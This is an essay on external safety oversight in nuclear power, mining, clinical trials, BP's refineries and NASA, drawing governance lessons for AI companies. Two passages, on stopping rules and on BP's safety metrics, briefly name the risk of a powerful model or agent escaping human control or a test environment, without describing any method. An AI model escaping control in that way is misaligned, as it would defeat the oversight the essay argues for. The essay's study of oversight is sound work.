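American nuclear operators have their own safety review boards. Senior staff and outside specialists typically meet a few times a year to review proposed changes and past incidents, and they report to senior executives. Each board sees mainly its own company's plants, so it may not know that a problem it considers normal would alarm people elsewhere.

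The US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to this non-profit organisation. INPO works alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its standards often go beyond the legal minimum. It describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO has a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, including people on loan from its members, and it expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025.

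INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating full reviews with visits by smaller teams. A full review has historically involved 18 to 25 experts. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine areas such as maintenance and training, and judge whether the plant's leaders put safety first. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the operating company's chief executive at an exit meeting. The team often adds impressions that it can't yet prove, so that the executive can deal with a possible problem early. External advisers to AI companies could usefully share unproven concerns too, as long as they kept them separate from their findings.

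INPO also briefs an operator's directors when they invite it and runs a course with Emory University for new directors of nuclear companies. If an operator ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the operator's chief executive and, if necessary, with its directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership.

The directors of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) are mostly chief executives of the companies it inspects, which is an obvious weakness. Partly for this reason, INPO has an external advisory board of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry, who advise both its management and its directors. No AI company has publicly given its outside advisers this direct access to directors.

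#### Confidential scores and shared insurance

INPO keeps plant reports and scores confidential because it thinks staff would otherwise be less frank. Members may not pass the reports on or use them to gain a competitive advantage. But if INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure the regulator finds out.

Operators have also told INPO to share its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), their collective insurer. ANI, an insurance pool that takes on part of NEIL's risk, says its own property programme covers all American commercial reactors. INPO's findings affect what operators pay for insurance, so a bad score can cost a company money even if the public never sees it. Operators also have reason to want strict inspections of one another's plants, because they share the cost of insured losses and could all face tougher regulation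 after an accident.

According to INPO, American nuclear plants were performing at record levels at the end of 2024, with radiation doses and workplace accident rates near their lowest ever. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, since government regulation and better equipment would also have helped.

### What reviewers missed at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, staff at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a large cavity in the head (lid) of the reactor vessel, where acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

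The cooling water, which contained boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the head and turned to steam, leaving the acid behind. Engineers had known about such cracks for about a decade. In 1993 the industry and the regulator concluded that inspections would reveal a leak long before it did serious damage. They expected the acid to form dry crystals, which corrode steel very slowly.

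Wet acid is much more dangerous. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) cites tests in which it corroded steel at around 4 inches a year, fast enough to get through the 6.63-inch head in about 20 months. Davis-Besse went nearly two years between its refuelling shutdowns in April 2000 and February 2002, so a leak could in principle have corroded all the way through the head between two inspections.

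The plant had plenty of warnings. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that acid and corrosion particles had clogged filters, and that acid had built up on air coolers and on the reactor vessel head. In 1998 staff found that acid had dissolved one nut on a valve and 93 percent of another. An engineer from the plant presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001, including that red or brown deposits were a sign of major corrosion. The task force thought that these lessons should have led the plant to discover the damage by spring 2000.

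Several groups could have caught the problem:

| Reviewer | What it did | Why this did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Review Board | Noted in 2001 that an active leak was fouling the air coolers | Staff already knew this |
| Independent Safety Engineering Group, part of the plant's organisation | Found weaknesses in the plant's handling of leaks in 1999 | No improvement seemed to follow, and the plant disbanded the group in 2000 |
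| Quality assurance auditors | Praised engineers in 2000 for thoroughly cleaning the head | They relied on a written report and did not look at the head or videotapes of it |
| Ombudsman for employees' concerns | Apparently did not process a concern about the cleaning | Nobody investigated it through that programme |
| The NRC | Knew for years about signs of a leak | It did not combine them in its assessment of the plant |

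AI advisers can probably learn the most from the auditors' mistake. Some managers knew that acid remained on the head, because workers had removed the cleaning equipment after one day to keep to the schedule. The auditors were entitled to examine the evidence but reported the opposite of what had happened. An AI adviser who reads that a company has "fully investigated" an incident should ask for some of the original records and have someone who understands them check whether they support the claim.

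The Nuclear Review Board noticed the right symptom and told staff about it, but nothing changed. A recommendation to find the source of the leak before restarting the plant, with a deadline and a named person responsible, would have been harder to ignore.

The plant also lacked people to follow up. It cut its engineering staff from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. Employees did not always report problems, partly because whoever reported one often had to fix it. FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, explained that staff had expected cracks to appear at older plants first, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

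Government oversight did not prevent the failure either. The NRC had recommended that plants at high risk of cracking inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. When FirstEnergy resisted, the NRC began preparing an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but it then accepted the company's case for running the reactor until 16 February 2002, 47 days past that deadline. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the task force later made 51 recommendations to the agency, whose senior managers endorsed all but two.

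In a confidential report, INPO warned operators that other plants might also be putting production before safety. The public learned of the report through a leak to the *New York Times*, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). Because INPO keeps its scores confidential, outsiders can't easily check how well it had rated Davis-Besse before the discovery. This is a serious drawback of confidentiality, since the public can't judge the inspectors without seeing what they said before a failure.

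### How Brumadinho's dam passed as stable

Mines often store tailings, the wet waste from processing ore, behind dams made partly of the waste. On 25 January 2019 one of these dams collapsed at an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, in Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, many of them workers at the mine, whose canteen stood below the dam. Four months earlier, the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable.

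Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, had hired TÜV SÜD. Like the factory auditors in Gujarat, the certifier depended for work on the company it was judging.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the stress acting on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. In 2017 a panel of outside experts convened by Vale recommended a factor of at least 1.3 for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. Potamos, a consultancy working for Vale, calculated about 1.06 for the Brumadinho dam and would not certify it on that basis. TÜV SÜD then calculated 1.09 and certified the dam, arguing that a lower threshold was acceptable.

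There is direct evidence of commercial pressure. In May 2018 Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably fail the test, and that strictly speaking they could not sign if it did. He expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. After the collapse, he told police that a Vale manager had asked whether TÜV SÜD would sign, and that he had understood this as a threat to its contract. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the disaster.

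In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million to settle the case, so the accusations were never tested at trial. But the engineer's email predates the collapse, so it can't be an excuse he invented afterwards.

Vale's advisers had given it the information it needed to question the certificate. They recommended 1.3, and the calculated figure was 1.09. The calculation was especially important because the dam showed few other signs of trouble. Four engineers who investigated the collapse at the request of Vale's lawyers reported in December 2019 that monitoring had given no warning of it.

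### Review boards for tailings dams

The disaster led the International Council on Mining and Metals (an industry body), the United Nations Environment Programme and an investors' group to publish the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* in August 2020. The standard is voluntary, but the council's members committed to follow it.

Under the standard, a company must appoint an independent tailings review board for any dam whose failure would have "very high" or "extreme" consequences. A dam can fall into these categories if its collapse could kill more than ten people or do very severe environmental or economic damage. For dams in lower categories, the company can appoint a single senior reviewer instead.

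The categories depend on how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. This rule is sensible because a company can't avoid a review by underestimating the chance of failure. An AI company could copy it by requiring outside review of any model that could help cause mass casualties if its safeguards failed, even if the company was confident that they would work.

The review board examines a dam's planning, design, construction, operation, monitoring and risk management throughout its life. Its members can't have been directly involved in designing or operating the dam, and they must certify in writing that they follow good practice on conflicts of interest. They report to an "accountable executive", who answers directly to the chief executive and must communicate regularly with the board of directors.

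The standard also requires a separate safety review of the most dangerous dams at least every five years, and the same contractor can't carry out two in a row. This helps prevent a firm from approving its own earlier judgement, though the mining company still chooses and pays each contractor.

A permanent review board could have made it harder for Vale to set aside the recommended threshold. Its members would have followed the dam over several years, and a named executive would have been responsible for acting on their concerns. But Vale already had outside experts, and the standard does not require it to tell a regulator when it rejects such advice. Condition 13 would have been more useful, because it would have brought the disagreement to the authorities before the collapse.

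### What AI companies would need to copy these arrangements

| Feature | What makes it work | Nearest equivalent for AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting of rejected advice | A licence, and a regulator that can act on the report | No known equivalent |
| Inspections by other companies' staff | Members who are willing to lend experts and show each other their problems | METR's work across several companies, though METR is not an industry body |
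| Scores that affect insurance prices | A collective insurer that sees confidential reports | No known equivalent |
| A numerical safety margin | Accepted engineering methods and thresholds | Thresholds that each company sets for its own models |

A government could adapt Condition 13 without licensing every AI model by requiring the largest developers to tell an agency whenever they reject an advisory board's warning about a severe risk. The agency would need technical staff to judge the warning and legal powers to act on it. California already has part of such a system, because it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

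INPO would be harder to copy because AI companies compete much more intensely than nuclear operators did in 1979, when most American electricity companies had regional monopolies. AI companies fear that outside evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors, so they would be very unlikely to show their training methods to a competitor's engineers. They could more easily inspect one another's incident response or security, where they have less to gain from secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, already lets members share safety information. It would need inspectors, scores and a way to discipline members to resemble INPO.

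Shared insurance would give those scores more weight, but it requires more than the companies' goodwill. American law requires reactor owners to insure against damage to their own sites, and the insurer can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors. AI companies' products change within months, and much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. An insurer that covered only the company's own losses would have little reason to charge for the risk to others.

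Engineering standards would give advisers something definite to compare a company's results with. AI evaluators have no such standards yet, and agreeing on a number would not be enough. At Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD avoided the experts' minimum safety factor of 1.3 by choosing a lower threshold. Someone other than the company and its paid certifier would have to set the threshold before the results came in.

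## Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Medical researchers routinely agree on a threshold before the results come in and ask a group of outsiders, called a data monitoring committee or data and safety monitoring board, to apply it. While a trial is under way, the committee can see whether patients on the new treatment are doing better or worse than the others, but the sponsor, usually the drug company behind the trial, cannot. Advisers to AI companies, by contrast, normally see only a small part of what the company sees.

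Outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed data monitoring committees in 1967. Somebody had to watch the results as they came in, because the treatment might be killing patients, but the people running the trial could hardly be objective. Keeping interim results secret also protects the trial. A sponsor that knew its drug was doing badly might change the outcome it was measuring, and doctors who had heard rumours might stop enrolling their sickest patients.

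### From the charter to the recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft that will replace guidance from 2006, and it is still not final, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. The law requires a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk serious illness or death.

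The sponsor generally appoints the committee's members, sometimes with the trial's steering committee. Most are doctors or experts in running trials, and at least one should be a statistician. They can receive fees but should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views on the treatment. An AI company that applied this advice strictly would exclude many of the people who know most about AI risk. FDA acknowledges that defining independence too narrowly also excludes many of the most knowledgeable people in medicine.

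The members and the sponsor then agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient joins. It sets out the questions the committee will answer, the data it will see, its meeting dates and the recommendations it can make. It also sets out the process for ending a member's service or disbanding the committee, including how FDA will be told the reasons. Google and DeepMind did not have to give any regulator a reason when they ended their panels.

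An independent statistician, who has no vote, prepares the comparison between the treatment groups. Meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can discuss recruitment, missing data and other practical matters with the committee. They leave before the closed session, where the statistician presents the results by group. Labelling the groups A and B doesn't make the figures safe to share, because anyone who later learned which was which would know the results.

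The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change, suspend or stop the trial. Most often it recommends no change, and it can report this in a single sentence. If it recommends a change, it should give clear reasons but only the data the sponsor needs to decide, because the trial may continue.

The sponsor makes the final decision on the committee's recommendations. If a recommendation concerns certain serious side effects, the sponsor must investigate and tell FDA if the drug may have caused them. FDA would like sponsors to report all other safety recommendations too but doesn't require it, so their duty is weaker than that of British nuclear operators. However, FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial, and a sponsor that ignored a warning would then have to explain why to the agency that decides whether it can sell the drug.

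### The mathematics of looking more than once

Suppose a drug has no effect at all. The committee compares the death rates in the two groups and divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. The result, Z, is the difference in standard errors. If the committee looked only once, it could treat any Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as a real effect and be wrong 5 percent of the time. Every extra look gives chance another opportunity to produce a false alarm:

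| Equally spaced looks, each using 1.96 | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

If a treatment has no effect, testing five separate sets of data at the 5 percent significance level gives a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent, chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower for five looks at a trial's accumulating data because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

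A stopping rule agreed in advance keeps the total at 5 percent by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule, a committee that plans K equally spaced looks stops at look k if:

|Zₖ| ≥ C × √(K/k)

Statisticians choose the constant C so that the chance of a false alarm over all the looks together is 5 percent. For five looks C is about 2.04, which gives these boundaries:

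| Look | Share of the data | Boundary, in standard errors | Chance of being beyond it at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The last column adds up to more than 5 percent because a trial that is beyond the boundary at one look will often still be beyond it at the next.

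If the data are divided into K equal blocks, each block's result is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and Sₖ is the sum of the first k results, then Zₖ = Sₖ/√k and the rule becomes |Sₖ| ≥ C√K. With five looks, the sum must reach 4.56 in either direction for the committee to stop at any look. A single block will almost never reach that by chance. The final boundary is only slightly above 1.96, so the early looks barely reduce the trial's power.

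Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They also weigh harms against benefits, since a small rise in side effects may be acceptable if the drug is saving lives. FDA therefore wants them to see data on how well the drug works, even when their main concern is safety.

### Heart drugs that killed patients

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats because they thought these beats could lead to a fatal loss of rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs prevented such deaths. Its researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to receive either a drug or a placebo. These were the patients the drugs should have helped if the theory was right.

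By the end of March 1989, 33 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo. That difference, about 3.7 standard errors, would have crossed every boundary except the first under the five-look rule above, though the trial had its own monitoring plan. The researchers stopped both drugs in April. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count of deaths from all causes as 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

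They continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk. That part also ended early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths, according to the trial registry entry reproduced by Veeva.

A doctor who lost one of these patients would have had little reason to suspect the drug, because heart-attack survivors often die of arrhythmias anyway. Only the comparison with placebo revealed the harm. Similarly, an AI company's incident file can list users who hurt themselves after long conversations with a chatbot, but it can't show how many would have done so without the chatbot.

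*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* mentions an early trial of a drug of this type in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The results could have provided a warning years earlier, but the researchers did not publish them at the time. A monitoring committee can protect the patients in its own trial, but doctors elsewhere will keep prescribing the drug if they never hear about the results.

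### The committee chair in Merck's Vioxx trial

Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether its painkiller Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. It was, but 0.4 percent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart.

Merck's policies required members of the monitoring committee for VIGOR, a trial of its drug Vioxx, to have no financial or emotional stake in the trial. Two weeks before the trial ended, Merck gave the committee's chair a two-year consulting contract. As the trial was ending, he also disclosed that his family owned $70,000 of Merck shares. None of this was public at the time. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007), in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, questioned the committee's independence, though they couldn't tell whether the money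 had made any difference.

Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, replied that the accusation came "with particularly ill grace" from people with their own interests. All four authors had worked as consultants for lawyers suing Merck, and Krumholz and his assistants expected to be paid about $300,000 for that work. That is a fair reason to read their article sceptically. But Mayer, who acknowledged that Merck was paying him, did not deny the contract or the shares when he defended the chair's reputation.

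A contract awarded two weeks before the end could have influenced earlier meetings only if the chair already expected it. It is hard to detect whether an adviser expects later work, so a company should agree not to hire its safety advisers for a year or two after they leave. It should also ask about their relatives' positions. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, treats even unpaid positions held by a member's immediate family as possible conflicts.

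The committee's expertise may have mattered as much as the chair's finances. Mayer described its members as rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, and called this a suitable mix for a study of stomach problems. His list included no cardiologist. Merck had chosen people who understood the harm it expected, but the most important harm was to the heart. OpenAI's well-being council could easily have the same problem if a chatbot caused harm unrelated to mental health.

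A later trial compared Vioxx with placebo in people at risk of colon polyps. Its committee recommended stopping because of heart problems, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, warns against stopping trials without following rigorous procedures. A trial of related painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease was stopped early without them, and he argues that its data can't be reliably interpreted. Stopping a trial protects the patients in it, but if the stop is handled badly, the question the trial was meant to answer can remain open for future patients.

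### AstraZeneca and the appeal to government

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its covid vaccine had been 79 percent effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. The trial's monitoring committee had seen newer data, and that evening it complained to the company and to two government agencies supporting the trial, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Within hours, NIAID publicly warned that the company might have given "an incomplete view of the efficacy data" (Gale, 2021).

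In a letter, the committee put the vaccine's efficacy at 69 to 74 percent, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), which cites the *New York Times*. According to HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021), AstraZeneca replied that its 79 percent figure came from a planned analysis of data up to 17 February, and that a preliminary look at the newer data gave consistent results. Later that week, the company published a revised figure of 76 percent, based on 190 cases.

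The correction was small, and the new figure was above the committee's range. AstraZeneca could reasonably argue that its original analysis was legitimate, but it should have mentioned that more recent results were available and looked less favourable. The committee was right to object, and its objection led AstraZeneca to issue a correction within days.

The monitoring committee for AstraZeneca's trial sent its complaint to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't delay or rewrite it. Monitoring committees normally communicate through the sponsor. When FDA wants a committee to consider safety data from another trial, for example, it may ask the sponsor to arrange a conversation. AstraZeneca's committee could go directly to the government because government agencies were involved in the trial and had a reason to listen.

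An adviser to an AI company could safely do the same only if her contract let her contact a named public authority about misleading safety claims. The contract could limit what she discloses to the disputed passage and the evidence needed to check it, which would address most concerns about trade secrets.

### Which AI decisions resemble a trial

The closest match to a clinical trial is a new chatbot feature that a company can switch on for some users and not others. OpenAI could have offered adult mode to a random half of the adults who volunteered for a study, chosen a measure of emotional dependence beforehand, and let a committee see the results by group. Detecting rare harms would require many volunteers. If one user in 10,000 normally suffered a particular harm in a year and the feature doubled that rate, a study would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance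 of detecting the increase with a single test at the 5 percent significance level. Few drug companies could recruit that many people, but ChatGPT has far more users than that.

Harm would be harder to measure for a chatbot than for a drug, because hospitals record deaths but a chatbot company rarely learns what happened to a user who stopped logging in. It might count worrying messages instead, but a substitute measure can be badly misleading. The heart drugs suppressed extra heartbeats as intended but increased the risk of death.

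AI companies can also use methods from clinical trials when they test a model before release. A company could agree with outsiders on the score at which it would delay a release, then have them run the test and see the results first. It should also fix the number of attempts. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck, and the company tries five slightly different versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Repeated looks at trial data raise the chance of error in the same way, except that here the error is false reassurance. Developers need test results to fix their models, whereas a drug company can wait until the end of a trial. A sensible compromise would be to share results freely during development but keep a separate final test that the company's engineers have not seen.

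Committees can also be too slow. The FDA considers them impractical for some short trials, but suggests pausing before each dose increase if safety requires a committee's review. An AI company could likewise pause after internal use, and again after a limited release, so that a committee can review the evidence before the next stage.

Stopping rules are a poor fit for the risk that a powerful model escapes human control. Researchers have no agreed measure of that risk and no control group. A stopping rule also needs harmful events to accumulate, and nobody should wait for several catastrophes before acting. A decision to stop has to rest on arguments and indirect evidence, which a committee can examine but can't reduce to a statistical boundary such as 2.04 standard errors.

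A drug company also risks the FDA rejecting its trial if it changes the rules after seeing the results. AI companies in the United States generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so one that abandons its threshold may lose only some credibility. An AI company could at least publish the threshold, the planned number of tests and the committee's charter before testing begins, so that outsiders would notice if it changed them later.

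## Outside panels at BP and NASA

BP and NASA got outside safety panels after people had died, whereas a clinical trial's monitoring committee starts work before anyone has been harmed. The accident at BP largely determined what its panel studied. The panel spent about 15 months on the company's American refineries, and BP's next disaster happened on a drilling rig. NASA's panel is permanent and covers the whole agency, but its warnings did not prevent the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

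### The Baker panel's access

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit when a drum vented highly flammable material straight into the air. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in or around trailers near the unit, and injured more than 170. The same equipment had released clouds of flammable vapour four times since 1995, but none had caught fire.

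The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates such accidents but does not regulate companies. In August, after two more serious incidents at the refinery, the CSB (2005) urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel. *Statement of CSB Chairman Carolyn W. Merritt* (Merritt, 2005) notes that this was the first urgent recommendation in the agency's eight-year history.

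BP agreed, and James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the 11-member panel, which included a union safety official, a retired admiral who had run the navy's nuclear reactor programme, and former oil and chemical executives. BP's chief executive appointed the members, but only a majority of the panel could remove one. BP paid for the work and could point out factual errors, but the panel alone controlled the text. The charter also required BP to give the report to its workers and the public. By contrast, even METR's best terms at Anthropic let the company redact some information.

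The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, visited all five refineries and held a public meeting near each one. Its members and staff interviewed more than 700 people and examined over 340,000 pages of documents. BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers, but nobody from the company or the union attended those with hourly workers. The panel also ran an anonymous survey, which 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors completed.

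Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Texas City, the panel relied mainly on an audit that BP had already agreed to in a settlement with OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator.

At Whiting, Indiana, the consultants checked the rupture disks on a tower. A rupture disk is a thin plate that bursts when the pressure gets too high, so that a relief valve behind it can release the gas. If pressure builds up between the disk and the valve, the disk may not burst when it should. In quarterly logs from the previous two years, BP's own operators had recorded too much pressure there for seven of the eight disks. The company fixed the problem quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

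BP withheld legally privileged documents, personnel files, certain emails and a few papers it considered sensitive, though it described some of these orally. The panel could not compel BP to hand anything over, but it believed the company had acted in good faith. Nobody searched BP's email systematically, which is a significant gap in a study of safety culture because people often write more frankly in emails than in reports.

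### What reached BP's directors

The panel mainly criticized BP for neglecting process safety, which means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and had judged the safety of its refineries mainly by their injury rates. Those rates were improving, but injury rates can improve even while corroding pipes make a major accident more likely.

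The panel suggested an additional measure, a process incident index:

index = 200,000 × incident points / hours worked

Each fire, damaging explosion, hazardous release or serious injury caused by the process counts as one point, and each death as ten. In the panel's example, a plant with 32 points over 800,000 hours of work scores 8, the number of points per 200,000 hours. An AI company that tracked only how often its chatbot refused harmful requests would overlook other dangers, as BP did, because that figure doesn't measure whether agents escape from a test environment.

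Management sent an annual safety report to a committee of BP's directors. The panel compared these reports with what it knew about the refineries:

| Report for | What management told the directors' committee | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Safety staff would monitor leaks and overdue inspections | Later reports gave no figures for either, while leaks rose at Toledo and overdue inspections at Whiting |
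| 2003 | Major incidents linked to the condition of equipment had fallen from 63 to 37 | BP's systems probably led refinery staff to report too few incidents |
| 2004 | There had been no material improvement in widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules | Auditors had first identified the problem the year before |
| 2005 | Excluding Texas City, performance had continued its improving trend | BP still relied too much on injury rates |

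The panel also objected that serious process accidents are too rare for yearly trends to mean much. This is a weak argument against the 2003 figures. If the true rate had stayed the same and the incidents were independent, chance would rarely produce a fall from 63 to 37, which is 26/√(63 + 37), or 2.6, standard errors. Underreporting is a better objection, because a company may record fewer incidents only because its staff report fewer of them.

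BP also combined its figures as they moved up the company, so executives in charge of refining no longer saw separate results for each refinery in their formal reports. If five refineries each had 100 overdue inspections, and one rose to 200 while the others each fell to 75, the total would still be 500. An AI company could similarly hide a dangerous model from its directors by reporting an average across all its models.

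Still, management had warned the directors' committee about widespread rule-breaking, and the directors could have asked for the missing figures on leaks and inspections. The panel concluded that the directors had not ensured that management put an effective process safety system in place, but it did not accuse them of breaking the law. The panel never met the directors as a group. It saw their committee's reports and parts of its minutes, which were not enough to show how hard the directors had pressed management.

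The panel's charter also barred it from assigning blame. This probably made it easier for BP to cooperate, but it left open whether BP had deliberately cut safety spending to save money. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence of this, while the CSB had blamed "drastic cost-cutting". The panel itself said, more cautiously, that it did not have enough information to decide.

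### The monitor and the regulator

The Baker panel worried that BP would lose interest as memories of the explosion faded. It recommended that the directors hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to them every year on whether BP was carrying out the panel's ten recommendations. It also said that BP should publish the monitor's reports and that the directors should get whatever expertise they needed to challenge what management told them.

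BP accepted all ten recommendations. In May 2007, it announced that its directors had appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired oil executive who had served on the panel, as the monitor (BP, 2007). He already knew the refineries and what the panel had meant by its recommendations. But he was judging a plan he had helped write, so he was not the best person to notice anything it had left out.

Wilson's term lasted until 2012, and BP published his annual reports, which generally described progress at the refineries and work still to do. In October 2009, however, OSHA proposed a fine of about $87 million over Texas City, mostly because it believed BP had not corrected hazards it had promised to correct in the 2005 settlement. BP disputed this, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards.

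The agreement, OSHA (2010), also credits BP with about 660 completed actions under the earlier settlement. Both assessments could be right, since a company can finish hundreds of tasks and still leave a few dangerous ones undone. A monitor should therefore report the number of completed repairs, list the most serious unfinished ones separately, and test some of the finished ones. OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the weaknesses in its monitoring system needs the same kind of check.

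The CSB's final report on the explosion also called for BP to appoint an additional director who knew about process safety. In November 2010, more than three years after that report and after a second disaster at BP, the company announced that Frank "Skip" Bowman, the retired admiral from the Baker panel, would become a director (BP, 2010).

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP had limited the Baker panel and Wilson to its five American refineries, as the CSB had recommended, so neither had reviewed its drilling, which a separate division handled.

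This limit was reasonable when BP set up the panel. The CSB was investigating a refinery, and five refineries were already enough work for 11 part-time members. A panel that tried to cover all of BP might have taken years to report, or looked at everything superficially.

But the panel had seen evidence that the problem extended beyond refineries. In its report to the directors for 2003, management linked a fire at Texas City with an incident at El Morgan, an oil field off the coast of Egypt, and blamed both on old failings in process safety. Management added that BP was applying its safety standard inconsistently across the company. The directors could have asked Wilson or another expert to check whether the drilling division had the same weaknesses.

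It probably had at least one of them. On the day of the explosion, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work. BP had made the same mistake at its refineries, treating a good injury record as evidence that a major accident was unlikely.

A broader remit for the monitor might not have prevented the explosion. The crew misread a crucial pressure test hours before it, and a monitor who reported once a year could not have corrected the mistake. At most, he could have warned the directors earlier that the drilling division was judging its safety by the wrong measure.

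After the disaster, BP set up a central safety division that could intervene in its operations, and the directors formed a committee to oversee its response in the Gulf. BP's internal investigation made 26 recommendations, mainly about drilling. In 2012 the directors appointed another independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to check whether BP was carrying them out. That year, as part of a criminal settlement with the US government, BP also agreed to two outside monitors, one for process safety and one for ethics.

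BP had thus acquired each expert, one for refining and one for drilling, after an accident in that field. It kept outside advice on refining after Wilson's term as monitor ended. The CSB (2016) recorded that an independent expert was still advising the directors' safety committee and that several directors with relevant experience had joined. The CSB accepted these changes as an alternative way of meeting one of its recommendations to the directors.

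### NASA's permanent panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test for Apollo 1 in January 1967. Because a statute established the panel, NASA can't abolish it as Google abolished its AI council. But NASA's head, the administrator, appoints the members, and the panel can only give advice. Under the original law, the panel was to review the safety studies and operating plans that NASA referred to it, so NASA had some control over the panel's agenda.

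The panel now sees much more of the agency. According to NASA, members observe operations and decision-making directly and talk to managers, employees and contractors. They hold public meetings every quarter and publish an annual report. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) went to Congress and the acting administrator, as a 2005 law requires. Because Congress decides NASA's budget, members of Congress can question the administrator about a warning and have some power to get it taken seriously.

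#### Before and after Columbia

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the safety of the space shuttle. NASA was short of money and had postponed safety upgrades and repairs to ageing ground equipment. He feared that nobody would know when the margin of safety had become too small, though he stressed that he was not worried about the next flight or the one after it.

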